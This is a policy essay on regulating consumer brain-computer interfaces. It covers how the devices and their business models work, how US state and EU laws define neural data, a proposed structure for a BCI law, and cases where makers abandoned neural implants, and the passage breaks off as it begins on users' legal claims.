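# Regulating consumer brain-computer interfaces: user control, platform lock-in, and lessons from social media, tobacco and gambling

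## What consumer brain-computer interfaces do and how their makers earn money

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records nervous system activity and turns it into an output, stimulates the nervous system, or does both. Hospitals and laboratories have used BCIs for decades. A consumer BCI is one sold to the public for a non-medical purpose, such as tracking focus at work, improving sleep, playing games, or controlling a phone or a pair of glasses. Most look like ordinary headbands, headphones or earbuds, and anyone can order one online for a few hundred dollars without seeing a doctor.

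Most consumer brain-computer interfaces avoid the testing that medical-device law requires because their makers claim no medical benefit. Lawmakers are now working out what rules should apply instead. Much of the answer depends on what a device picks up, where the data goes, and who pays whom.

### The main kinds of device

Most consumer BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp or around the ears pick up small voltage changes that appear when very large groups of neurons fire in step. The skull blurs the signal, so a headset registers the combined rhythms of millions of cells and cannot isolate any single one. That is enough to separate broad states, such as drowsy from alert, and with practice to tell apart a handful of deliberate mental acts, but not to recover a sentence someone is thinking, a memory, or an opinion. The headsets' estimates of states such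 as attention or fatigue can be wrong. A smaller group of headbands shines near-infrared light into the head (fNIRS) to track blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity.

Wristbands use electromyography (EMG) sensors on the skin to record the electrical activity of muscles, which reflects commands from motor neurons. Software can turn this activity into a click or a swipe, sometimes from a movement too small to see. An EMG band gives little information about mood or attention. It does not record brain activity, but a legal definition that includes the whole nervous system would usually cover it.

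Stimulators use electric current, magnetic fields or ultrasound to change nervous activity. Some consumer devices pass a weak current through the scalp, but most send current to peripheral nerves, according to the *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, an industry survey by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The vagus nerve, which links the brainstem to the organs of the chest and abdomen, is a common target. Makers promise better mood, concentration or cognitive performance. Ultrasound can in principle reach deeper and narrower targets than current applied at the surface. All these methods raise or lower activity in a nerve or brain region, and the effect varies with placement, dose and person. They can't implant thoughts or skills. A stimulator that acted reliably on the brain's reward circuits would raise much more serious concerns.

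Implants put electrodes on or inside the brain. They record far more precisely than devices worn outside the skull, and in clinical trials they have let paralysed people move a cursor just by intending to. But they require surgery, which carries risks, and their owners cannot take them off.

### From electrode to server

The Crown, an EEG headset from the company Neurosity, has eight channels and samples each of them 256 times a second. It therefore records 2,048 values a second, or about 3.7 million in half an hour. Much of the variation in those values does not come from the brain. Neurable's *Frequently Asked Questions* for its earlier headphones, the MW75 Neuro, lists chewing, talking, movement, poor skin contact and a nearby microwave oven as sources of noise. So the software first cleans the signal and drops or flags unusable stretches. Then it measures the strength of the remaining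 signal in each frequency band. The alpha band, for instance, covers roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second and tends to strengthen when a person rests with closed eyes.

A software model called the decoder then turns the neural signals into a command or an estimate of a mental state. The MW75 Neuro's decoder produced a focus level from 0 to 100 for each minute of a session.

People's brain signals differ, so a decoder has to be calibrated to each user, which takes the user's time and data. Some products require a separate training step. Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets and software for issuing mental commands, asks users to train the system first and then classifies their signals with Gaussian mixture models. These models describe each command as a set of overlapping bell curves that mark where its signals tend to fall, and the software matches a new stretch of signal to the command that makes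 it most probable. Users also get better at producing mental acts that the software can tell apart. Other products calibrate in the background. Neurable warned MW75 Neuro owners that their scores might not match their experience until they had recorded a few hours of sessions. In both cases, the user puts effort into a calibration that may be useless with another maker's headset.

The headset sends its results by Bluetooth to a phone app, which passes them to the maker's servers. Makers divide the processing differently among the headset, app and servers. Neurable's head, Ramses Alcaide, told TechRadar (*They're real*) that the MW75 Neuro did all its processing on the device and that the data was anonymous as soon as it left. The claim of anonymity is hard to reconcile with Neurable's own description of its accounts, which hold the user's email address, first name, birth year and handedness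 as well as focus data.

The processing chain produces voltages, band strengths, scores, and advice based on the scores. The voltages are neural data under any definition, since the term means measurements of nervous-system activity. Laws differ on whether it also covers what software infers from the voltages.

A closed-loop system measures the user's neural response and changes its output accordingly. For example, a playlist might shift with the listener's state, or a game might get harder while the player's attention is high. A headset that only draws a chart at the end of the day is not a closed-loop system. The MW75 Neuro was a mild case of one, because it suggested "Brain Breaks" based on the signals it recorded.

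### A current product: Neurable One

Neurable launched its successor, Neurable One, on 1 October 2026 at $499. *Neurable One wireless headphones have built-in brain-computer interface* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the headphones carry 12 EEG sensors in the ear pads and that the app shows focus, cognitive load, cognitive speed and a "brain battery". *Neurable's Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout* (Pero, 2026) also lists "capacity", an estimate of how much a person can focus before burning out, and the peak frequency of the alpha rhythm. It adds that the headphones now take readings passively while someone wears them, whereas earlier models collected data only in sessions that the user started. This change may matter more to a regulator than any new score.

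According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布*, Neurable processes the headphones' readings in its cloud and keeps them for up to 18 months. Users can ask for deletion at any time and can export data on the EEG frequency bands as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. If "band" data has its usual meaning, the file contains values calculated from the voltages, not the voltages themselves, which is less than another maker would need to rebuild a decoder from scratch. The headphones still play music and cancel noise without the app. Recording reduces battery life from 22 hours to about 12.

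Neurable currently charges no subscription. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 30 November, make the app free with a compatible device and allow the company to add paid features later. Users must be adults living in the United States and must open an account.

Cooper (2026), in *Neurable One review*, credited the headphones with helping him stay focused. This is weak evidence that the sensors work, since wearing any device that scores attention might improve it. Pero, writing at launch, was more doubtful. Hair gets between the electrodes and the skin, and he expected real-time readings from home EEG to be inconsistent, partly because EEG earbuds he had used had not always tracked his sleep accurately. Barr (2026), in *I Let a Brain-Scanning Headset ‘Prime’ My Focus*, a trial of a gaming headset that Neurable developed with HP's HyperX brand, raised the more basic problem of how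 to establish that a person is truly focused, so that the score can be checked.

Neurable's current terms are a better guide to what a buyer gets than its advertising. The company advertised "lab-level accuracy" for the MW75 Neuro, according to Engadget's *Neurable's brainwave-tracking Master & Dynamic headphones*. In its terms, it calls its metrics estimates, notes that fit and movement can affect them, and gives no warranty that they will be accurate or reliable.

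### The market

Using data to January 2025, the Centre for Future Generations counted 271 companies worldwide that work only on neurotechnology. Of these, 153 (56%) were consumer firms and 118 were medical, though the Centre's summary rounds the consumer share up to 60%. Wellness and fitness was the largest consumer group with 52 firms, followed by gaming and virtual reality with 32, research tools with 31, data analytics with 27 and services for employers and other businesses with 11.

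EEG is the core technology for about 64% of the consumer firms, compared with 26% of the medical ones. Electrical stimulation accounts for roughly 9% of the consumer market, fNIRS for 5% and EMG for 2%. The atlas lists no consumer implants.

These figures are counts of companies, not sales or users, and they exclude every large firm with other lines of business, including Apple, Meta and Samsung. Leaving them out probably understates EMG in particular, because Meta sells an EMG wristband with its display glasses. The dataset may also include firms that have since closed, and it probably undercounts companies in Asia.

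The atlas clearly shows that these companies are small and young. The average consumer firm has 21 employees, compared with 86 for a medical one, and 52% of consumer firms already have a product on sale. Among the consumer firms that report both figures, funding is about six times revenue. Rules that depend on the maker having a large compliance department, or still existing in five years, will not work for most of this market.

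### What each source of revenue rewards

A company that makes its money by selling hardware is paid once for each device. It gains nothing directly from an extra hour of use, which is good for the user. But servers and updates for an old model cost the company money every year, and its next sale depends on the customer wanting a new one.

Subscriptions give makers a financial reason to keep users after the initial sale. Muse's Athena headband costs more than $450 plus a continuing subscription, according to the National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado. Emotiv also sells its research software by subscription, and a user's first login needs an internet connection so the program can confirm that the subscription is active. A maker can keep subscribers by being useful or by making it hard to leave, and its accounts look the same either way. Some makers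 reject the subscription model. Neurosity, for example, promises Crown owners that they will never have to pay a subscription to access their data, and it opens the raw EEG to outside developers.

Data is harder to price, and for now companies seem to use it mainly internally. Neurable's users license the company to use their de-identified data to improve its models, and the licence continues after they delete their accounts. Emotiv uses anonymised recordings from its cloud to develop algorithms. Neurable says that it does not sell data, and Emotiv says that it sells none without explicit permission. Both still have an incentive to collect data, because a firm with more hours of recordings can build a better decoder and a newcomer cannot easily catch up. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* says that an October 2026 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation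 and Development makes a similar point, that neurodata is becoming a valuable resource for product development and personalisation. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that companies harvested tens of millions of hours of EEG without users' explicit consent.

Creditors can also sell a company's data. Neurable's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which predates Neurable One, allowed personal information to pass to a buyer of the company or to third parties in a bankruptcy. Bankruptcy is a realistic possibility in an industry of 21-person firms that depend on investors' money.

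Neurable also licenses its sensors and software to other manufacturers for use in headphones, hats, glasses and headbands, according to Trend Hunter's *Neurable Licenses Its Mind-Reading Tech To Wearable OEMs*. Licensing gives Neurable a financial incentive to get its technology into more products. It also means that the company whose brand is on a device may not be the one that runs the decoder.

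App stores and advertising are still mostly prospective sources of income for BCI makers, but both are long established elsewhere. An app store's owner takes a share of what other developers sell, so it benefits from offering many apps and from being the only way to reach customers. Apple could take on this role for BCIs, as it has already made brain signals a category of input for its devices. Advertising income depends on attention, so it rewards time spent and knowledge of the user's state. A headset that estimates when someone is tired or receptive would supply both. Neurable's 2024 policy rules out using focus or brainwave data to personalise the company's own marketing, but the company reserved the right to change the policy at any time.

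Most makers will mix these models, so it is hard to infer their motives from their prices. Neurable One looks like a simple hardware sale, but its free app has space for badges and "streaks", which reward unbroken daily use. The designers may just think that regular use helps people, but it also produces more data and would give the company more habitual users if it ever started charging for the app.

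### How far implants are from the shops

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A company runs a pivotal trial to gather the main evidence for a marketing application, so the FDA has not yet approved the device for sale. Surgeons still have to implant it, and researchers have to follow the patients before the agency can judge the results. If the trial succeeds, Neuralink could apply to sell the implant for medical use in people with a grave illness and few alternatives.

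Neuralink's aims go beyond treating patients. Its mission statement covers both unmet medical needs and unlocking "human potential", and Musk has talked for years about implants for healthy people and a closer link between human minds and AI. The company would need a different justification for implanting healthy people, because a risk that is worth taking for someone who is losing the ability to move and speak may be absurd for someone who wants to type faster. The Centre for Future Generations does not rule out a gradual shift from medical to elective use, and compares it with the shift that occurred in cosmetic procedures.

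## Deciding which products and uses the law should cover

If a law defines consumer BCIs too narrowly, makers can swap a sensor or reword a label and keep selling much the same product. A definition that is too broad covers keyboards and smartwatches, because almost everything a body does involves a nerve. Legislators have defined the scope in several ways, and some of their definitions leave out products they seem to have meant to cover.

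### What medical and consumer law already reach

In the US, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. In practice, the FDA leaves low-risk products alone as long as their makers claim only general benefits, such as better sleep or sharper focus. The same electrodes can therefore be regulated as a medical device if the maker claims they relieve ADHD, but not if it claims only that they improve concentration. The FDA considers some wellness products too risky for this treatment, and its 2019 guidance gave a stimulator sold to improve memory as an example. Companies have nonetheless sold stimulators directly to Americans for more than a decade, often without FDA review.

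Doctors may further blur the boundary between consumer and medical products. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) that the American Academy of Neurology now describes consumer neurotechnology as a de facto adjunct to clinical treatment, even where the maker disclaims any medical purpose.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is the main regulator of wellness products. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices. *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos) states that these can include how a company collects, uses and shares neural data. But the FTC has to argue each case separately, and it cannot regulate medical devices directly. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also covers apps that track sleep or mental health, but mainly requires companies to tell people after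 their data has been exposed. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects a headset owner only if a hospital, insurer or similar body handles the data.

The FTC's main power does not oblige a company to publish a privacy policy or to let users see, correct or delete their data. A company that breaks a precise promise has deceived its customers, so the FTC can pursue it much more easily than a company that promises nothing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, surveyed 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024 and found that 60% gave customers no information about neural data specifically.

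The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the purpose the maker states on the label, in the instructions and in the advertising. But Annex XVI extends the regulation to six groups of products that have no medical purpose but carry risks similar to those of medical devices, such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers. One of the six is equipment that stimulates the brain with electric currents, or with magnetic or electromagnetic fields, that "penetrate the cranium". In 2022 the European Commission put this equipment in class III, the highest risk class, so an outside body has to assess it before sale even if the maker claims only that it improves gaming.

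Annex XVI is a useful model because its coverage depends on what a device does to the body, so a maker cannot avoid it by changing an advertisement. But its wording leaves large gaps. It does not cover headsets that only record, or devices that use ultrasound, which is a pressure wave rather than a current or an electromagnetic field. On a natural reading, it also leaves out devices that send current to the vagus nerve through the ear or neck, and most consumer stimulators work on peripheral nerves.

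The EU relies on general law for devices that only record. The General Data Protection Regulation covers all personal data and sets stricter rules for health data, but it is unclear whether a focus score counts as health data. The EU AI Act bans some manipulative systems, as well as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

### How US states define neural data

Four US states have extended the extra protections in their existing privacy laws to neural data. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the wording of these laws.

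| State and start date | Nervous system | Non-neural signals | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Central and peripheral | No express exclusion | Covers only data that someone uses, or means to use, for identification |
| California, January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes data inferred from them | Stricter rules apply only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics |
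| Montana, October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate | Binds only organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Central only | No express exclusion | None |

Connecticut limits its law to the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), which keeps the focus on devices such as EEG headsets. Victory doubts that anyone can cleanly separate signals from the central and peripheral nervous systems, because the two are so closely linked. Peripheral signs such as heart rate and breathing can also reveal stress or arousal.

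There is a sensible reason for California's exclusion. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis of the bill that all human actions, planned or spontaneous, arise from the nervous system. Without the exclusion, a record of someone's typing might count as neural data. But the exclusion also means that the law protects an estimate of a person's mood derived from an EEG but not the same estimate derived from heart rate, sweat and voice.

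Colorado's condition that neural data be used for identification is the most limiting. Companies use neural data to estimate focus or sleep and rarely to identify people, so the law may cover very few consumer products. When drafters add neural data to an older law, that law's limits apply to it too. Montana's legislators amended a genetic privacy law and may have kept its definition of "entities" by accident, but as written, the law places no duties on a headphone maker that has no genetic data.

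Size thresholds are another inherited limit. California's privacy act applies only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million, trade in the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Many consumer neurotechnology firms are probably too small to meet any of these thresholds. Connecticut's amended law applies to almost any business that handles sensitive data, whatever its size. It may therefore cover more neurotechnology makers than California's does, even though its coverage of the nervous system is the narrowest of the state laws.

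Vermont took a different approach in 2026 by listing rights. Its new law, H. 814, recognises mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, non-discrimination, the right to change one's mind about a neurotechnology, and protection from unauthorised interference with brain activity or personality. These rights go well beyond data, and the right to change one's mind would matter a great deal to someone trying to stop using a company's device. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no provisions on how people can exercise the rights, how companies should honour them, or how they would be enforced.

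### The federal bill and California's new workplace law

The Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, could eventually give the US a single definition. It would direct the FTC to study how companies collect and use data that can reveal thoughts, emotions and cognitive states. In May 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine reported that the bill had not advanced and expected no progress in an election year. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

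Most of the legislative activity is in the states. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) counted nine new neural-data bills in six states in the first six weeks of the year, one of which would bind only government bodies. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, may provide some coordination. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, chairs the commission's study committee on mental privacy, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*.

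In August 2026 the non-profit newsroom CalMatters reported on two bills before California's legislature. AB 1542 would have stopped businesses from selling sensitive personal information, including neural data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). He signed the other bill, AB 1883, on 30 September.

AB 1883 bars employers from using a surveillance tool that relies on AI to recognise or predict a worker's emotional state, or to collect neural data, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, and some defence, space and aircraft work is exempt. Grocers, hospitals, wine growers and local governments opposed the bill, arguing that it would stop them from using tools that detect theft or encourage safe driving. Legislators narrowed the bill from earlier drafts, collected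 in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), that also restricted facial recognition, gait analysis, and inferences about religion or disability.

The final text has an ambiguity that other drafters should avoid. It bans the collection of neural data, then adds that the section does not prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety". That clause could create a full exception for safety, or it could mean only that ordinary safety tools remain legal. Companies already sell headbands that monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners. Under a full exception, employers could keep using them, and employers who want neural data for other reasons could easily claim safety as the purpose. It is unclear which reading a court would choose.

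### What UNESCO and the OECD recommend

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-medical use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) notes that the Recommendation creates no enforceable prohibitions but serves as a shared baseline for national reform. The paper also suggests that informed consent, which the Recommendation emphasises, may not be enough when users may neither understand nor control the software's probabilistic guesses about their mental states.

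The October 2026 OECD paper includes a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms generally sort their data into four groups: non-physiological data, physiological data, inferred data (such as a model's estimate of someone's emotions), and ancillary data (such as device metadata). Because they already separate measurements from inferences, a law that treats the two differently would not require them to make an unfamiliar technical distinction.

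Most of the firms said they were unsure how the law classifies neurodata and how medical-device, AI and privacy rules fit together. The OECD recommends that governments clarify both points, spell out who is responsible for data as it passes between companies, agree on common standards and secure ways of sharing data, and cooperate across borders. Its analysts oppose a single set of rules for every application.

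Jared Genser, outside counsel to the Neurorights Foundation, told LaCasse he was most struck that the firms reported contact with medical-device regulators but almost none with data protection authorities. The sample of sixteen firms is small and may lean towards medical companies. But if the pattern holds among consumer firms, data protection authorities, which have the most relevant powers, know little about the industry. Britain's data protection regulator plans to consult on neurodata guidance in early 2027.

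### Source, inference or use

A rule can apply based on where a signal came from, what someone infers from it, or what someone does with that inference. The choice among these matters more than how any definition is worded.

The Neurorights Foundation wants the law to protect neural data as such. Genser's version would treat both the data and inferences drawn from it as sensitive from the start. The foundation's strongest practical argument comes from its survey of 30 companies, 29 of which appeared to have access to their customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. About two-thirds allowed sharing with third parties. Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist who campaigns for such laws, told The Record in *Neural data privacy an emerging issue as California signs protections into law* that companies already collect neural data from gamers and meditators and sell it.

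Involuntary disclosure is another argument for special rules on neural data. Colorado's legislature found that collecting neural data always involves some of it, and that people who agree to a limited use may not know what or how much they are giving away. A person can decide not to type a sentence but cannot hold back part of an EEG. *Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* compares neural data with genetic data, for which legislatures have written special rules, and calls its own position "neuro-exceptionalism".

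People disagree about how much the signal reveals today. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste list inner language, emotion and sexual orientation among the things that consumer scalp devices can infer. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, says such headsets cannot detect the content of thoughts and that makers profit from the belief that they can. The foundation's description seems closer to the truth for products now on sale. Farahany, who favours strong protection, told CalMatters that neural data currently reveals less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate, but she expects this to change as sensors and AI improve. That is a good reason to protect recordings now, since a company can keep an EEG for years and run a better decoder on it later.

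In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) accepts that neural data needs protection but thinks protecting it is far from enough. He criticizes many of the state laws' definitions as too narrow because they leave out the peripheral nervous system, although of the four compared above, only Connecticut's leaves it out. His larger criticism is that better definitions would not solve the problem, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from data unrelated to neurons. He concludes that protecting the mind requires a radical change in how the law regulates personal data in general.

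An inference-based rule would apply whenever a company sets out to estimate someone's mental state, whatever sensor it uses. The World Economic Forum (2025) supports a version of this but acknowledges that regulators would need specific criteria for deciding when data collection amounts to inferring a mental or other health state. Those criteria may be hard to write, because a music service that guesses what its listeners feel like hearing is also, in a sense, estimating a mental state. Because the rule depends on intent, it would also miss a device maker that stored raw EEG for years without yet trying to infer anything from it, whereas a rule based on the data's source would cover that company.

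In the US, a law that restricts inference might also face constitutional challenges from companies, because the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information can be protected speech. Yaeger (2026), in an article on Minnesota's proposed framework, counts constitutional barriers among the fundamental challenges to regulating neural privacy.

The Open Knowledge Foundation goes further than Solove and opposes special laws for neurotechnology. It argues that competition law, consumer protection, child protection and interoperability standards have often prevented harm better than dedicated statutes, which industry lobbyists can shape. It also argues that other technologies produce biased inferences and alter mental states too, so a law built around "neural data" would leave gaps for companies to exploit. I find the second argument stronger than the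 first, because the foundation's own demands would require new legislation. They include liability for harm regardless of intent for every BCI, a right to move a trained neural profile to new hardware, and advance bans on uses such as workplace monitoring and profiling students' attention. General consumer law contains little of this.

José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues for regulating how brain data is used in his essay for The Transmitter, *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). The essay begins with the case of Guido Girardi, a physician and former Chilean senator who bought an Emotiv headset and chose the free licence. It gave him no access to his own recordings, while the company kept them in its cloud and could share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour in August 2023. Muñoz, who contributed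 to a brief supporting Girardi, believes that rules based on use would protect people without halting basic research, which also depends on collecting and sharing brain data.

The facts fit his argument, since the problem was the retention and possible sharing of the data, not the measurement itself. But supporters of special protection can also cite the case, because Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it.

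Rules on use are most attractive where someone else has power over the wearer. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), a United Nations report from October 2026 warns that courts could one day admit brain signals from a gaming headset or wellness gadget as evidence. Employers and insurers might also want the data. Davis Wright Tremaine found no major provider whose terms explicitly forbid using a device's outputs in decisions about jobs, insurance or diagnosis. A warning that a focus score is "not a medical diagnosis" does not stop an employer from asking for the score.

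Compliance with rules on uses is hard to check. A regulator can open a headset to see whether it contains electrodes, but has to inspect a company's internal systems to learn what happens to the recordings. Banning one use may also favour companies that don't need it. Farahany argued that the California ban on data sales might push a small firm towards subscriptions, but a company as large as Meta could keep the data and use it for its own advertising.

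California considered combining the two approaches in SB 44, which would have applied to a type of device and limited how businesses used its data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025) describes a bill that would have let businesses use neural data from a BCI only for the purpose for which they collected it, and required them to delete it once they had achieved that purpose. LegiScan's *CA SB44* (2026) shows that the bill failed in February 2026.

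### Three products tested against each definition

Suppose a shop sells EEG headphones that give the wearer a focus score, an EMG wristband that turns small finger movements into clicks, and a laptop app that estimates attention from the user's gaze and facial expression. None of the makers claims a medical benefit or handles genetic data, and none uses the signals to identify anyone.

| Rule | EEG headphones | EMG wristband | Camera app |
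|---|---|---|---|
| US medical-device rules | Escape | Escapes | Escapes |
| EU Annex XVI | Escape | Escapes | Escapes |
| Colorado | Escape | Escapes | Escapes |
| California privacy act | Covered | Probably covered, without the stricter rules | Escapes |
| Montana | Escape | Escapes | Escapes |
| Connecticut | Covered | Escapes | Escapes |
| California AB 1883, if an employer uses the product | Covered, unless the safety clause applies | Probably covered | Probably escapes |
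| A rule on inferring mental states | Covered | Escapes while it reads only commands | Covered |

The California and Connecticut results assume that the maker is large enough for the statute to apply. It is unclear whether California's law covers the wristband, because its maker could argue that muscle signals are only a physical effect of nerve activity and that any information about the nerves is inferred from non-neural data. I think a court would probably reject this argument because the law expressly covers the peripheral nervous system, but nobody has tested it. If the wristband only turns movements into clicks, it infers no characteristics, and California's stricter rules would not apply in any case.

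None of the laws in the table covers the camera app, although it produces the same kind of score as the headphones. This is most surprising for AB 1883, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft described employers using webcams to judge whether staff were paying enough attention. The enacted law bans AI tools that infer an "emotional state", and attention is probably not one, so a company could replace its EEG headsets with webcams and keep scoring its workers' concentration without breaking the law.

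The table has no row for a use-based rule because the result would depend on the buyer. Such a rule might allow all three products at home but forbid an employer from using a score from the headphones or the app when deciding pay.

A vagus-nerve stimulator that records nothing produces no neural data, so the four states' data laws do not cover it, and Annex XVI probably does not either. Privacy statutes were never likely to solve this problem. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's September 2026 statement *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Group on Ethics urges governments to look beyond data protection to the devices, models, cloud services and business practices that work together, partly because such systems can shape thinking through continuous feedback.

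No single trigger covers all four products sensibly, so a law on consumer BCIs should attach different duties to different triggers. Duties about safety, support and the owner's control of the device should apply to any product sold to the public that records nervous-system activity to produce an output, or that stimulates the nervous system by any physical means, whatever its maker claims. That would include devices that use ultrasound or stimulate the vagus nerve. Duties about data should cover recordings of nervous-system activity, which may reveal more in future, and estimates of attention, mood or fatigue that a company derives from any measurement of the body. The camera app would then fall under the same data rules as the headphones. These rules would leave out inferences from browsing history, which Solove would rightly call a large omission, but a BCI law that tried to include them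 would become a general privacy law and probably never pass.

Outright bans should depend on how the technology is used, starting with employment, insurance and schooling. California already partly combines the approaches. AB 1883 limits both neural data and emotion inference in one setting, and from January 2027 new state privacy rules will protect more people when businesses use AI to make significant decisions about them, including decisions that draw on brain data. Whatever brings a product or use under the law, small companies should not be exempt from its basic duties, because they make up most of the industry.

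## Giving owners control of the device they bought

Someone who buys a BCI owns the electrodes, the battery and the casing. The software usually comes under a licence, and some of it may run on servers the maker pays for. The maker can therefore change how the device works or disable it years after the sale, either deliberately or by going out of business.

### What a maker can switch off

| Layer | What it does | What the maker can do after the sale |
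|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Senses or stimulates | Stop selling electrodes, ear pads and batteries, or refuse repairs |
| Firmware (software stored in the device) | Runs the sensors, radio and any stimulator | Reject code from anyone else, or disable a function |
| Decoder | Turns signals into commands or scores | Withdraw it, or change it so that old and new scores no longer compare |
| Account | Identifies the user and checks payment | Suspend it, or demand agreement to new terms |
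| Updates | Fix flaws and keep the app working on new phones | Stop issuing them, or use one to remove a function |
| Servers | Store recordings, check logins and sometimes run the decoder | Shut them down |

Many devices accept only firmware that the maker has digitally signed with a secret key. This keeps attackers from installing their own code, but it also keeps the owner from doing so.

A headset can become unusable when its maker stops supporting the software it depends on, even if the hardware still works. If the app has to log in before it connects to the headset, shutting down the login server disables the product immediately. An app that only stops getting updates may keep working for years, until a new version of the phone's operating system breaks it.

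If the company behind Neurable One closed its servers, owners would still have a decent pair of headphones but would probably lose the focus scores. Owners of Neurosity's headset are better off, because outside developers with access to its raw EEG could at least try to write a replacement app.

### Three implants whose makers stopped supporting them

The best-documented failures involve medical implants. Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people a crude perception of light and dark. More than 350 people had received one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, and the company began phasing it out in 2019. Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants* reports that upgrades ended in March 2020, when Second Sight announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees. The company had promised "future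 hardware and software upgrades" on its website.

The implants each kept working until something broke, and then nobody would repair them. Science Friday describes how one user, Barbara Campbell, was changing trains in the New York subway when she heard a few beeps and her artificial vision vanished. Users whose systems fail after support ends can leave the dead device in the eye or have surgery to remove it.

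Autonomic Technologies (ATI) made a stimulator for cluster headaches, which are attacks of extreme pain on one side of the head. Over 700 people lost access to the software that controlled their implants after the company ran out of money in late 2019, according to Uni Nova's *Help in a technological no man's land*. New Atlas' *Brain implants are going obsolete, like old phones. What happens next?* instead attributes the closure to regulatory fraud. The implants still worked, but *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) reports that ATI would not let users adjust the protected software they needed to recalibrate them. Access returned only after another company bought ATI's intellectual property and the FDA gave the device a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review.

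Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, lost an implant that was working well. She had received it in a trial, and it warned her of coming seizures. When investors withdrew and its maker, NeuroVista, failed in 2013, nobody remained to monitor the implant or replace its battery. Her husband offered to buy it, but NeuroVista refused, partly because it contained proprietary parts. Surgeons removed it although she badly wanted to keep it. One participant in the trial later said that losing the implant had taken away a "part of me."

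### What counts as abandonment

After a Royal Society meeting in 2023, eleven specialists, two of whom had implants themselves, tried to define abandonment. Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, published the result in JAMA Network Open in 2024. Their search found 734 articles, of which only seven dealt with the subject, so the definition rests mostly on the group's own judgement. Any one of four failures is enough:

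- Nobody tells the patient, as part of consent, what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support, or that there are none.
- Those responsible fail to provide reasonable support until the end of the device's labelled lifetime.
- They fail to deal with an immediate need, such as an infection or reprogramming, that could make the device unsafe or less effective.
- A trial fails after the consent process left out continued access to the device, and the organisers make no reasonable effort to help patients who benefit from it.

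Researchers may have to end a trial because the device is dangerous or ineffective, and this is not in itself abandonment. Okun and colleagues ask researchers to warn participants that this could happen, notify them if it does, and direct them to other treatment.

The labelled lifetime is the most useful part of the definition for consumer law because it gives buyers a date to hold the maker to. But the definition sets no minimum lifetime, so a maker could satisfy it by putting a short one on the label.

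Okun and colleagues say that devices worn outside the body raise fewer of these concerns. The medical harm is clearly smaller, since an owner can take a headset off and losing a focus score is far less serious than losing sight. But the commercial causes of losing support are the same. ATI's users had working hardware and no software, which could happen to the owner of any headset with a cloud decoder. Neurotech Reports groups ATI's failure with that of eNeura, another migraine company whose customers lost support for reasons unrelated to whether the therapy worked. eNeura's device was a magnetic stimulator that people held against the head, so users can lose support even for a product that needs no surgery.

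### Why users' legal claims usually fail

Two 2026 articles in the North Carolina Law Review find that abandoned implant users have very little recourse in US courts. The main precedents concern Amgen, which in the 2000s stopped trials of a Parkinson's drug delivered into the brain through surgically placed tubes. Some participants believed the drug was working and sued to keep receiving it.

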